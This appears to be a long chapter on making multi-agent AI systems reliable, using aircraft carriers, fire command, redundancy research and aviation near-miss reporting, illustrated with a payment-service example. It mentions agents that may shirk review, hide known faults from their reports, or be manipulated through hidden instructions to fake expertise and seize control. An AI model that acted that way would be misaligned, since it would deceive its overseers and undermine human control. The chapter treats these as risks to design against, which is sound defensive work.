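An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy. Rochlin and colleagues often saw the constant formal orders and salutes they had expected, but flight operations worked differently. Officers from many units planned the next day's flights by arguing with one another, in person and by phone, and a superior gave a direct order only in the rare cases when they couldn't agree. Once aircraft were moving, events could happen too fast to consult the chain of command, so even the lowest-ranking sailor could stop flight operations. One senior officer called these arrangements "overlays," structures that lie on top of the formal one and apply as circumstances require. Many officers changed roles repeatedly in a single day.

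*Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* (Roberts, Stout and Halpern, 1994) reports the same pattern on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. The way people made decisions changed often, and men at the lowest levels could make important decisions. The paper links these changes to accountability and to features of the work, such as technical complexity and rare events with catastrophic consequences.

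Rank still mattered. Rochlin and colleagues call it the lubricant that makes the informal processes work, likely in part because a superior whose position is secure loses nothing by letting a junior decide. In the Combat Direction Center, crucial decisions fell nominally to relatively junior officers, while a number of other people were "just watching" and keeping track of the work.

### Incident command

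Firefighters have a more formal way to move authority. Under the incident command system, one person commands the response to an emergency and assigns others to standard roles as the incident grows. The system is bureaucratic, with ranks and written rules, yet it lets a fire department assemble a different temporary organization for each fire. Fire Engineering's *Transfer of Command* lists reasons to change commanders, such as an incident that becomes more complex or another agency that has legal authority over the site. It says there are no fixed rules for when to do so.

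An informal takeover can leave crews unsure whose orders to follow. FireRescue1, a trade site for firefighters, describes the "command thief," who corrects the commander over the radio or bypasses the command structure to give crews orders directly. It also cites a 2001 study by Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts, which warns that leaders may assign people to every position on the organization chart and leave too few to fight the fire.

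The incident command system has a mixed record. Moynihan recounts in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* that its success in forest fires led the US government to prefer it for emergencies generally, and that it then seemingly failed during Katrina. None of the later official reviews questioned the basic approach. The reviews may have been right, but a method is hard to evaluate if it gets credit for successes but no blame for failures. Builders can more safely rely on the trade press's narrower advice to make each transfer explicit and create only the roles the incident needs.

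### What agents do with an expert

Pappu and colleagues tested whether agents would organize themselves around an expert. Each of the four agents first answered the question alone, and then the team discussed it for four rounds and voted. The teams tended to average their members' views.

In one of the exercises taken from research on human teams, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. The error score adds up how many places each item is from its position in NASA's ranking. One agent received NASA's reasoning and scored about 15 by itself. Its team scored about 25, whether or not the others knew who the expert was. The instructions had even told them to start from the expert's full ranking and avoid averaging. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that human teams generally match their expert once they know who it is.

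When all four agents had NASA's reasoning, the team's error was about 16, so the discussion itself wasn't the problem. An automated search for better instructions cut the ordinary team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, but only with instructions to copy the expert exactly. The expert alone did better, at 13.6.

The transcripts suggest that teams fell short of their expert because they compromised instead of deferring. In one transcript from the moon exercise, the expert refused to rank a portable heater higher because the crew would be on the sunlit side in temperature-controlled suits. A colleague acknowledged the argument but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert in this exercise (r = 0.55) and in one about a student election (r = 0.69), as did teams whose expert gave way. A third exercise, about a yacht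 fire, showed the same tendency, but too weakly to rule out chance. These are correlations, and Pappu and colleagues did not test their suggestion that training models to be agreeable is partly responsible.

The study's best-known figures, losses of 6.3% to 41.1%, come from a separate test on five benchmarks. In the abstract, these figures describe teams that knew who the expert was, but in the results table they are for teams that didn't know. The losses are relative to an ideal score, which a team would reach by following the best agent on each question. No single model comes close to that ideal on every benchmark.

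| Benchmark (% correct) | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Teams that did know who the expert was had losses of 3.7% to 24.2%, calculated the same way, and they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. Pappu and colleagues conclude that agents fail at using expertise more than at finding it. The moon exercise supports that conclusion, but SimpleQA and MATH-500 don't fit it well, because naming the expert closed at least three quarters of the gap to the ideal on both. The researchers also used the correct answers to identify the expert for the benchmark teams, which is help that no real organization gets.

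In all three exercises, which used teams of two, four and eight agents, larger teams did worse relative to their expert. Compromise may also explain why a saboteur that started from the worst possible ranking did little to worsen teams' results. But those teams had no expert, so the test doesn't show whether agents can follow an expert and resist a saboteur at the same time.

The findings about compromise, team size and sabotage all come from exercises with two small, old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. Some of the benchmark teams included newer models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and made better use of a named expert. That might be because of the models or the different tasks. Pappu and colleagues have published their test code, so a builder can repeat the exercises with the models the organization will run.

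In every version of the study, the team's answer was decided by majority vote, and the expert's vote counted the same as any other. The experiments therefore test only whether an expert can persuade its colleagues, not what happens when it makes the decision. In the moon exercise, a system that used the expert's ranking would have beaten every team discussion. This is the best argument for having software move the decision to the expert instead of asking the other agents to defer.

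A builder could also move the knowledge and leave the decision where it is. Software can copy one agent's evidence to another in seconds, which a sailor can't do for his captain with twenty years of experience. Four agents with NASA's reasoning did about as well as one. In the payment service, the orchestrator could read everything the storage agent has read. This is simpler than moving authority and often good enough. It works less well when the evidence fills fifty files, when there is no time to read it, or when the better-informed agent runs on a model that is better at the problem.

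### When one agent beats a vote

Suppose that the payment organization faces a yes-or-no question, such as whether to undo a release. One agent is right 90% of the time on such questions and two colleagues are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. (These numbers are illustrative.) A majority vote is right if the expert and at least one colleague are right, or if the expert is wrong and both colleagues are right:

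0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.792.

The vote therefore succeeds 79.2% of the time. If the organization instead follows one agent, and picks a colleague by mistake with probability *q*, it succeeds with probability

0.9 − 0.3*q*.

Following one agent is better than voting as long as *q* is below 0.36. Picking the agent at random would give *q* = 2/3 and a success rate of 70%, so an organization that can't reliably recognize the expert would do better to vote.

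The limit on *q* depends on how much more accurate the expert is than the other agents. If the expert is right only 75% of the time, the vote succeeds 72% of the time and *q* has to stay below 0.2.

Voting works less well when agents share errors. If the two colleagues run on one model and always make the same mistakes, they outvote the expert whenever they disagree with it, and the vote succeeds only 60% of the time, which is worse than picking an agent at random. With a correlation of 0.5 between the colleagues' errors, the vote succeeds 69.6% of the time, about the same as a random pick. Agents that share a model probably have correlated errors, so the true limit is likely higher than 36%, though nobody should rely on that without measuring the correlation.

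### Recognizing the expert

Access to the evidence is the most reliable sign of which agent is best informed, because software can check it. The change history shows which agent last altered the faulty part, and the access logs show which agents have read the relevant data. An agent can still misread what it opened, so it should quote the exact lines it relies on.

A track record is useful only when it is long. An agent that is right 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting at least nine out of ten incidents right. Among six such agents, there is a 25% chance that at least one will do that well by luck. Serious anomalies are rare, so a builder may wait years for enough of them, and a model upgrade makes the old record doubtful. Planted faults can supply more cases, as long as they resemble the real ones.

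Stated confidence is the weakest sign of which agent is best informed. Language models often give wrong answers without hedging, and an agent can claim to be confident without any evidence. An admission of ignorance is more informative, so the software can rule out agents that report low confidence, but it shouldn't choose one for reporting high confidence.

A quick prediction can provide evidence of whether an agent has the expertise it claims. The software has each candidate predict the result of a harmless test, runs the test and compares the predictions with the result. This takes a minute or two, an acceptable delay once the dangerous operation has stopped.

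### The handover, step by step

Suppose a payment service releases a change to how it stores records of completed charges, and forty minutes later customers start being charged twice. The orchestrator's standard response is to undo the release. But the older code can't read the new records, and at 1,200 charges an hour there are already 800 of them. If the deployment agent undoes the release, the service will lose track of those 800 charges and may repeat any that it retries. Only the storage agent is in a position to know this, because it designed the new format.

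The deployment agent sees six duplicate charges in ten minutes, when it expected none, and declares an anomaly. Any other agent could have done so. The declaring agent must report what it observed but doesn't have to explain it, because requiring an explanation would keep agents from reporting problems they had noticed but didn't understand. The software then pauses automatic retries and new releases, both of which are safe to stop, and alerts the on-call engineer. She may take ten minutes to answer, so the agents begin without her.

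Fire officers can rely on judgment about when to transfer command, but agents tend to continue their current task. The builder should therefore write down triggers for a transfer that software can detect, such as a count outside its normal range or a standard repair that has failed. An agent's own doubts can also be a trigger.

To find the agent that knows most about the anomaly, the software sends the observation to every agent. In Dietterich's summary, high-reliability organizations also spread word of an anomaly widely instead of along a fixed reporting path, hoping that someone with the right expertise will see it. Each agent replies with anything it has changed or seen that might be connected, the evidence for it, and what it expects to happen if the deployment agent undoes the release.

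The orchestrator predicts that the duplicates will stop. The storage agent predicts that the older code will find no record of the last 800 charges. The software runs the older code on a copy of the data, and the code finds none of those charges, as the storage agent predicted. The storage agent also has the best access to the evidence, so it becomes the candidate.

An agent that built the faulty part often knows it best, but may also hold the mistaken assumption that caused the fault. The carriers have others watch a junior decision-maker, and the same practice helps here. The reviewer can follow the storage agent's work and stop it without taking over the decision.

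If no candidate has better evidence than the rest, the software shouldn't pick one anyway. The halt stays in force until the engineer answers.

The storage agent receives temporary authority for thirty minutes. It may decide whether and when to undo the release, and it may convert the new records into a format that the older code can read. The authority does not cover charging or refunding customers, changing alerts, or extending the time limit.

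Only one agent at a time holds authority over the decision. While the storage agent has it, the deployment tool rejects any order from the orchestrator to undo the release. This prevents another agent from taking over the decision more reliably than an instruction to respect the new arrangement would. The orchestrator keeps its authority over unrelated work, which keeps the whole organization from getting involved in the incident.

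The software records who holds the authority, why it chose that agent, what the limits are and when they expire, and sends this record to every agent. It adds each decision as the storage agent makes it, along with any objection. If the storage agent crashes or fills its context window, a replacement can continue from the record. Afterward, the organization can compare the storage agent's predictions with what happened and add the result to that agent's track record.

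The storage agent's temporary authority ends when it finishes the repair, when the time runs out, or when the engineer takes over. Software then removes the permissions, so this doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. If time runs out during a conversion, some records could be left in the old format and others in the new one, so the tool should start a step only if enough time remains to finish it.

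The storage agent also gives the orchestrator a short statement of what it must not do yet. Without this statement, the orchestrator might return to its original plan and undo the release before the conversion is complete. Any code the storage agent changed under its temporary authority goes through ordinary review.

This proposed procedure combines practices from aircraft carriers and fire services. It adds many components that can fail, so a builder might use it only for anomalies where the standard response could make matters worse. Knight Capital's staff faced such an anomaly when they removed working code during the emergency and increased the losses.

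### An agent that pretends to know

A system that gives power to experts also gives agents, or the people who control them, a reason to fake expertise. An attacker could hide instructions in text that an agent reads, such as an error message from a bank, to make the agent claim that it understands the fault and ask for control. Xian and colleagues warn that agent systems are considerably more prone to manipulation than single models because they are decentralized and sensitive to defective components. An honest agent that is confident but wrong about the fault would pose much the same risk.

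Returning to majority votes wouldn't remove the danger. Suppose one colleague in the earlier calculation is an impostor that always votes for the wrong answer. The vote succeeds only if the expert and the other colleague are both right, which happens 54% of the time. Following one agent does better as long as the organization picks the impostor less than 40% of the time and the expert otherwise. The saboteur in Pappu and colleagues' exercises did little damage partly because a ranking of 15 items can be only slightly wrong, whereas a release is either undone or left in place.

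But success rates don't measure how much harm each failure does. An impostor that wins a vote influences one decision, while an impostor with open-ended authority can make many. Every agent should therefore have the authority to stop operations, but the authority to act should be kept narrow. A false stop in the payment service usually loses time and some sales, whereas a false repair could delete the records that prevent double charges. Dietterich similarly proposes letting AI systems halt operations without giving them the power to decide what happens next.

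Stop authority still needs a precise definition, because stopping a safeguard, such as by muting an alert or pausing a reviewer, is dangerous. The builder should list the operations that any agent may halt, such as releases, retries and charges, and leave every safeguard off the list.

An attacker may also want the service to stop. Halting all charges for ten minutes blocks 200 of them, and a manipulated agent could do this repeatedly. The tool could let any agent halt charges for five minutes, but require the engineer or a second agent that has examined the evidence to extend the halt. After two unconfirmed halts in an hour, further requests from the same agent could go to the engineer instead of taking effect immediately. This departs from the Navy's rule, under which a sailor keeps his stop authority even after being wrong. It also means an honest agent's third warning might be correct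 but take effect too late. A builder can reasonably accept that risk for halting all charges, where false stops are expensive, and leave the power to halt releases unlimited.

The software should choose which agent has authority to act based on evidence it has checked itself, such as the change history and the test of the older code, and ignore what agents say about their own or one another's expertise. It can offer that agent a short list of repairs that the organization has rehearsed and can reverse. Anything irreversible needs the engineer's approval. With those limits, an impostor that passed the prediction test could still choose the worst repair on the list, but the reviewer could stop the repair and the deployment agent could reverse it.

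Narrow authority will sometimes delay a correct repair. If the storage agent discovers that it must correct 30 customers' balances, it has to wait for the engineer, even if it is right and she takes ten minutes to answer. That wait is tolerable because the service is halted and isn't creating new duplicates. Where an operation can't safely stop, waiting does more harm, so the builder has to decide in advance which irreversible repairs an agent may make alone.

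## Adding redundant agents and checkers without losing reliability

Several safeguards in the payment service have one agent check another's work. Extra checkers help only if they miss different faults, and copies of one language model mostly miss the same ones. A second checker that uses a different model and different evidence can provide most of the benefit of adding checkers. Agents may also take less care when others are checking. This is much less certain, but a builder can test for it.

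### The case for redundancy

The Berkeley researchers counted redundancy among the main reasons for the carriers' success. The logic comes from engineering. If two parts each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, both will fail only one time in a hundred. A group can therefore be far more reliable than any of its members, and no sailor has to be perfect if a dozen people around the ship are keeping track of the arresting-gear settings.

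Independence matters most here, because a dozen people reading the same faulty gauge would be little more reliable than one. The people on the carrier had different jobs and stood in different places, so one might notice what another had overlooked.

### How redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States hurried to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why more guards could make these facilities less secure.

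His first reason was common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail from the same cause. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a well-known software experiment in which people separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

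The second reason was shirking, in which one member makes less effort because they expect others to do the work or catch the error. In 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. The second pilot should have independently confirmed what the helicopters were. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes how the pilot couldn't see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot assumed the other had identified them correctly.

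The third reason was risk compensation, which means that people take more risk because they believe a safeguard is in place. The space shuttle Challenger is an example. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, the second as a backup. When the contractor's managers approved the launch, one of the reasons they gave in writing was that the second seal would hold if the first did not. But the cold stiffened both seals, so the backup had the same weakness as the first.

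These three mechanisms show that redundancy can backfire, not that it usually does. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replied that Sagan's arguments only prove that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still help substantially. He noted that Sagan acknowledged this. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-cause failure. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how often redundancy backfires in real organizations.

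### Three reviewers, with numbers

Suppose the payment service's coding agents introduce 50 faults in every 1,000 changes, and one diligent reviewer misses 10% of them, so five faults reach customers. The builder then adds two more reviewers and lets any of the three block a release.

If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, a given fault gets past all three with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. But if 30% of each reviewer's misses have a cause that all three share, such as a misleading sentence in their instructions, that cause alone lets 3% of faults through. Another 0.03% or so get through because each reviewer misses them for a separate reason (0.07³). The total is about 3%, thirty times the rate when misses are independent.

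Next, suppose each reviewer checks less carefully because it relies on the others to catch what it misses, and its miss rate rises to 30%. If the reviewers still share 30% of their misses, the team misses 0.09 + 0.21³, or about 9.9%, of faults. Finally, the coding agents might take less care because three reviewers check their work, and introduce twice as many faults.

| Arrangement | Faults written per 1,000 changes | Share missed | Faults that reach customers |
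|---|---|---|---|
| One diligent reviewer | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Three independent reviewers | 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Three reviewers, 30% of misses shared | 50 | 3% | 1.5 |
| The same three, relaxed | 50 | 9.9% | 5 |
| The same three, relaxed, with careless authors | 100 | 9.9% | 10 |

In the last row, the service pays for three reviews and releases twice as many faults as it did with one.

This result depends on the reviewers relaxing in the same places, for example by all skipping the same slow test, which makes shirking itself a common cause of misses. If their extra misses were independent, the shared portion would stay at 3%, the separate misses would add 0.27³ (about 2%), and the team would miss only 5%. Even with careless authors, the service would then do no worse than it did with one diligent reviewer.

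Shared causes also limit how many reviewers are worth having. With diligent reviewers, the second cuts the share of missed faults from 10% to 3.5%, and the third cuts it to 3.03%. More reviewers cannot bring it below 3%.

Each added reviewer still adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of good releases, independently of the others, three reviewers will block about 14%. The builder could require two reviewers to agree before blocking a release, but a fault would then get through whenever any two missed it, which happens 2.8% of the time even with fully independent reviewers.

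### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models appear to share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

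Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Two models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same company, but also if both were accurate, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has publicly described a connection. Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of the pattern, since a faulty key would count accurate models as wrong for giving the same right answer.

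Kim, Garg and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself. A reviewer in the payment service could likewise approve a coding agent's error that it would have made too, or reject correct work that it would have gotten wrong.

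*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to the payment service. It revives N-version programming, an old idea in which several separately written programs vote on each output. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests and had groups of the remaining solutions vote.

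About 66% of pairs of flawed solutions failed together significantly more often than chance. For unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, the share was 72%. As a result, voting helped only a little. A single solution passed all of a problem's tests 88% of the time on average, and a group of five did so 91% of the time. The table shows the gain from using groups of five as a share of the gain expected if solutions failed independently.

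| What the five versions had in common | Gain achieved when shared | Gain achieved when mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, while varying the prompts hardly helped at all. Giving three copies of one model different reviewer personalities therefore probably won't make them much more independent.

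Mixing models can also lower reliability, because a weaker model can outvote a better one. The most reliable pairing of models reached 97%, while GPT-OSS, the strongest model, reached 98% alone. A builder should measure the best single model before paying for a team. Letting a weaker model raise an objection is safer than giving it an equal vote.

Different symptoms were poor evidence of different faults. For one problem, 34 flawed solutions failed in 16 different ways, but most made the same mistake of judging a grid of values by its overall dimensions instead of by how the values were arranged. Likewise, two reviewers in the payment service might write quite different reports but both assume that a missing confirmation means a failed charge.

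The models in this study were mostly small or older ones, and contest problems are tidier than commercial software. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this tidiness should make the models' failures more independent, since a clear specification leaves less room for shared misunderstandings. Their estimate of how often models would fail together by chance treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the shared failures may come from hard tests. The cause matters little to a builder, because a fault that is hard for every reviewer to see will get past all of them.

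### How many voters a team is worth

A formula from survey statistics converts a group of similar voters into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose *n* agents vote, each vote has variance *v*, and any two votes have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

A group of *m* independent voters would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

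*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0, ten agents count as ten independent agents. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, so any fixed positive correlation limits how much adding agents can help.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applied the formula to teams of up to 30 agents that answered questions and then debated them. With one small model, the estimated correlation was 0.56 on hard arithmetic problems and 0.85 on hard multiple-choice questions. At those correlations, ten agents are worth 1.7 and 1.2 independent voters, respectively. At 0.56, even a hundred agents would be worth only 1.8.

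Those two correlations measure how similar the agents' answers were. Reliability depends more on how often the agents were wrong together, and that correlation looks worse. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether each answer was right or wrong, they estimated correlations of 0.87 to 0.89 for debating teams, which makes ten agents worth about 1.1 independent ones.

The formula applies to votes, so it doesn't directly cover a team in which any reviewer can block a release. But the same correlation can be used to estimate how often two reviewers miss the same fault. If each misses a share *p* of faults, both miss

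*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 10% and *r* = 0.88, both reviewers would miss 8.9% of faults, so the second would catch only about a tenth of those the first missed. Reviewing code differs from answering questions, so the real correlation could be much lower. The earlier assumption that reviewers share 30% of their misses corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, which may be optimistic for copies of one model.

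Mixing three families of models in a team raised the ceiling from 1.2 to 1.9 effective voters on the multiple-choice questions and from 1.7 to 2.9 on the arithmetic. These are ceilings on the variety of answers, and both are still below three, which would be one independent voter per family. Most of the models were small, but a larger model from the same family had higher correlations, so stronger models may have the same problem.

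A builder can estimate how a large team of agents will perform by testing small ones. Estimates from teams of two, three and five agents predicted the results of larger teams with an average error of 12% or less.

### Whether agents shirk

The Ringelmann effect is named after a French engineer who found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they do alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna use the name for teams of AI agents because output per member falls in a similar way, but they explicitly don't claim that agents in large teams stop trying. Their agents showed no obvious drop in effort. In teams of ten working on arithmetic, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one about 18 times as often as they changed a right answer to a wrong one. The team gained little because its members converged on the same answers.

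Shehata and Li claim to have found loafing in the study where models went along with two named auditors who had supposedly agreed on a wrong number, but the results look more like conformity. The models had no real colleagues to leave the work to. And if they were relying on colleagues, adding more should have lowered accuracy. Yet GPT-5.4's accuracy on the software problems was lowest with two auditors (23%) and higher with five (37%), although the mix of auditors also changed.

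One part of the experiment comes closer to testing risk compensation. The researchers told the model that a single auditor would correct its errors, without saying that the auditor favored any answer. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, accuracy changed by at most four percentage points. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. It adopted the wrong number in only about 7% of those runs, so in most of its failures it gave neither that number nor the right one. The model may have left the work to its auditor, but the study can't rule out other effects of the changed prompt.

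The evidence therefore doesn't establish that agents shirk. Reviewers can approve bad work for other reasons, as they did in the Anthropic study, and a superficial check by a lone reviewer can't be shirking if nobody else was going to check.

Shirking could still develop without any agent intending it. Suppose a builder tries several versions of a coding agent's instructions and keeps whichever finishes the most requests after review. A version that skips its own tests will look fast and safe as long as the reviewer catches its mistakes. By keeping that version, the builder selects an agent that depends on the reviewer. Scoring each version on its work before review would avoid this.

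The people in charge may be more likely than the agents to take more risks when safeguards are added. An owner who sees three approvals on every release may allow more releases a day or stop paying for a slow test. If so, the agents' error rate will stay the same while the service becomes more dangerous.

### Testing an author for risk compensation

A builder can test whether a coding agent takes more risk when it expects review by giving it the same tasks with different descriptions of what happens next. In one group of runs, the builder tells the agent that three reviewers will check the change. In a second, the builder tells it that the change will go directly to customers. A third group gets an unrelated sentence of similar length, to control for the effect of extra text. Everything else stays the same, and all the work goes to a test system.

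The builder should measure the work before any reviewer touches it:

- the share of changes with a fault, as judged by hidden tests
- the number of tests the agent ran and files it opened
- how often it chose a riskier option, such as deleting old payment records instead of archiving them

If the agent runs fewer tests when it expects reviewers, that is evidence of shirking. If it works just as hard but deletes records more often, that is evidence of risk compensation. A rise in faults alone could come from either. A drop in faults after review would not rule out either, because the reviewers could be catching enough faults to mask a decline in the agent's own work.

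Such an experiment needs about 435 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in faulty changes from 5% to 10%. Running that many tasks would be impractical with human programmers, but agents can do it in a test system within days. The builder should repeat the experiment after changing models.

If the effect appears, hiding the reviewers from the author might remedy it. Agents still need to know something about one another's work to avoid conflicts like the double charge, but the author can learn which settings other agents depend on without learning how many reviewers will read its code.

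### Making checkers differ

Giving two agents models from different companies removes only some of what they share. Ghanem lists several kinds of overlap, and the last column of the table below shows how they apply to the payment service.

| What the author and reviewer share | What can go wrong | A check that differs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both treat the same flawed code as normal | An ordinary program that tests for the fault |
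| Model or developer | They make similar errors, and the reviewer favors familiar work | A model from another company |
| Tools and context | One false summary misleads both | Direct access to the bank's logs |
| The specification | Work that follows a wrong specification passes every check | A test that the customer pays only once |

Training data is the hardest of these to vary, because developers at different companies draw on much of the same public code. An ordinary program can be more independent than another model, but only for the faults it covers. In the earlier example, three reviewers missed about 3% of faults, nearly all from shared causes. A fourth reviewer with the same weakness would miss those faults too, but a program that caught half of them would cut the miss rate to about 1.5%.

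The check in the last row catches mistakes that the others can't. If the specification treats a missing confirmation as a failed charge, the code, the review and the ordinary tests can all conform to it while the customer pays twice. At least one check should therefore be based on what the customer needs, independently of the specification.

Reviewers should also work without seeing the author's assurances or one another's verdicts, just as the agent that investigates an anomaly does not see the first diagnosis. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, debate made agents more alike but did not make teams measurably more accurate than agents that reconsidered their own answers. On hard science questions, all thirty agents agreed on a wrong answer 48% of the time after debate, compared with 35% after working alone, and no voting rule can correct a unanimous mistake. Once the verdicts are in,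 one well-supported objection should be enough to hold the release.

The same applies to the on-call engineer. As Ghanem points out, a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. For a few of the riskiest releases, the tool could first show her the change and the test results, and show the agents' approvals only after she records her own opinion.

### Planting faults to check the reviewers

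A reviewer that approves everything looks the same as one that receives only good work. To tell them apart, the builder can plant known faults in the work and count how many the reviewer finds. Nuclear plants test their guards similarly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security* reports that each operating American plant faces a mock attack about once every three years, with lasers in place of bullets. An agent organization can test its reviewers far more often.

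Suppose the payment service plants one fault among its 40 changes every working day. After ten weeks, the reviewer has missed five of the 50 planted faults. Its estimated miss rate is 10%, but with so few faults the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Running extra faults through a copy of the review process would narrow that range without slowing real work.

A builder can also use planted faults to test whether a second reviewer is worth its cost. Suppose the first reviewer misses ten of 100 faults, and the second also has a miss rate of 10%. If their misses are independent, the second should catch about nine of those ten. If they share 30% of their misses, it should catch six or seven. If their misses have a correlation of 0.88, it will catch about one, and the builder should replace it with a different kind of check.

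Ghanem proposes a more specific test of whether a reviewer shares its author's blind spots. The test divides the reviewer's miss rate on the author's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws that somebody else planted. A ratio of 1 suggests independence, and a higher ratio suggests that the two fail together. If the reviewer misses 30% of the coding agents' own flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3.

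This ratio has two problems. The builder knows only about the author's faults that somebody eventually found, so it is better to collect them from practice tasks with thorough hidden tests. The planted faults may also be easier to spot. Showing both sets to a reviewer from another company helps to check this. If its ratio is also 3, the author's faults are probably just harder to spot, or all the models share the weakness. Ghanem proposes the ratio but has not yet used it to measure agents that build and test software.

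A fault planted in a working service could be released by mistake, so the deployment tool should keep a private list of planted faults and remove each one before release, whatever the reviewer decides. The faults should resemble real ones and vary from week to week, because a reviewer that learns to recognize the planted ones will score well without getting better at catching real ones. A few could come from past incidents, and an engineer could write others to cover faults that no agent has yet made.

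### One owner for each serious fault

Adding reviewers can leave nobody clearly responsible for a check. In the helicopter shootdown, two pilots shared the job of identification and neither completed it. The same could happen in the payment service if its role specifications tell three reviewers to "look for payment problems." One reviewer might test the code, another might read the logs, and each might assume that someone else had tested a late retry.

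The builder can avoid this by naming one owner for each serious kind of fault. The first reviewer might own double charges and the second lost payment records, though each can still report anything else it sees. The owner must attach the result of a test it ran itself, and the deployment tool rejects a release if that result is missing or if the owner cites another agent's check. This requirement must substitute for the personal responsibility that a sailor might feel.

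The on-call engineer should be responsible for the whole arrangement. She decides which faults need an owner, reads the results of the planted-fault tests, and removes reviewers that catch nothing the others miss. When somebody proposes more releases a day because three reviewers now approve each one, she can ask what share of planted faults all three missed.

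## Getting agents to report near-misses and using the reports

Near-misses reveal weaknesses before anyone suffers harm, but only if somebody records them. Pilots report theirs because a separate agency receives the reports and the regulator can't normally use them to punish anyone. Agents leave detailed logs, so a builder depends less on the agents' honesty. But software can't find every near-miss in a log, and agents often leave out faults they know about. A builder should therefore collect near-misses from both logs and agents, keep the reports out of the agents' scores, and use the overlap between the two sources to estimate how many near-misses both missed.

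### How aviation collects near-misses

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of a TWA airliner two months later. The United pilots told their company, but according to NASA (2021) there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the following spring. In April 1976 it became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs.

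Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report an unsafe event or a hazard to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to the *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has figures to the end of 2023, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine several reports of the same event into one record, and may phone a reporter with questions. They then remove all identifying details, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt, and destroy the original report.

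The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023 (106,087 for the year), but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The count therefore depends heavily on how much people fly and how willing they are to report.

NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, so when a report describes a hazard, NASA's analysts send an alert, without names, to whoever has the authority to act. They had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge an X painted on the pavement and move it closer to the runway, so that pilots wouldn't mistake the area for a taxiway in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern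 and arranged to correct them. NASA presents these as successes but doesn't count how many alerts led to a change, so these examples don't show how many accidents the system has prevented.

### Why the regulator doesn't receive the reports

A pilot who reports her own mistake to the FAA, which can suspend her license, gives it evidence against herself. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency expected to learn more if NASA received the reports instead. The FAA doesn't ask NASA for the reports, NASA doesn't reveal who wrote them, and a federal regulation bars the FAA from using them in enforcement. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

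If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it waives the fine or suspension as long as the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days, didn't break the rule deliberately and has had no violation in the past five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence.

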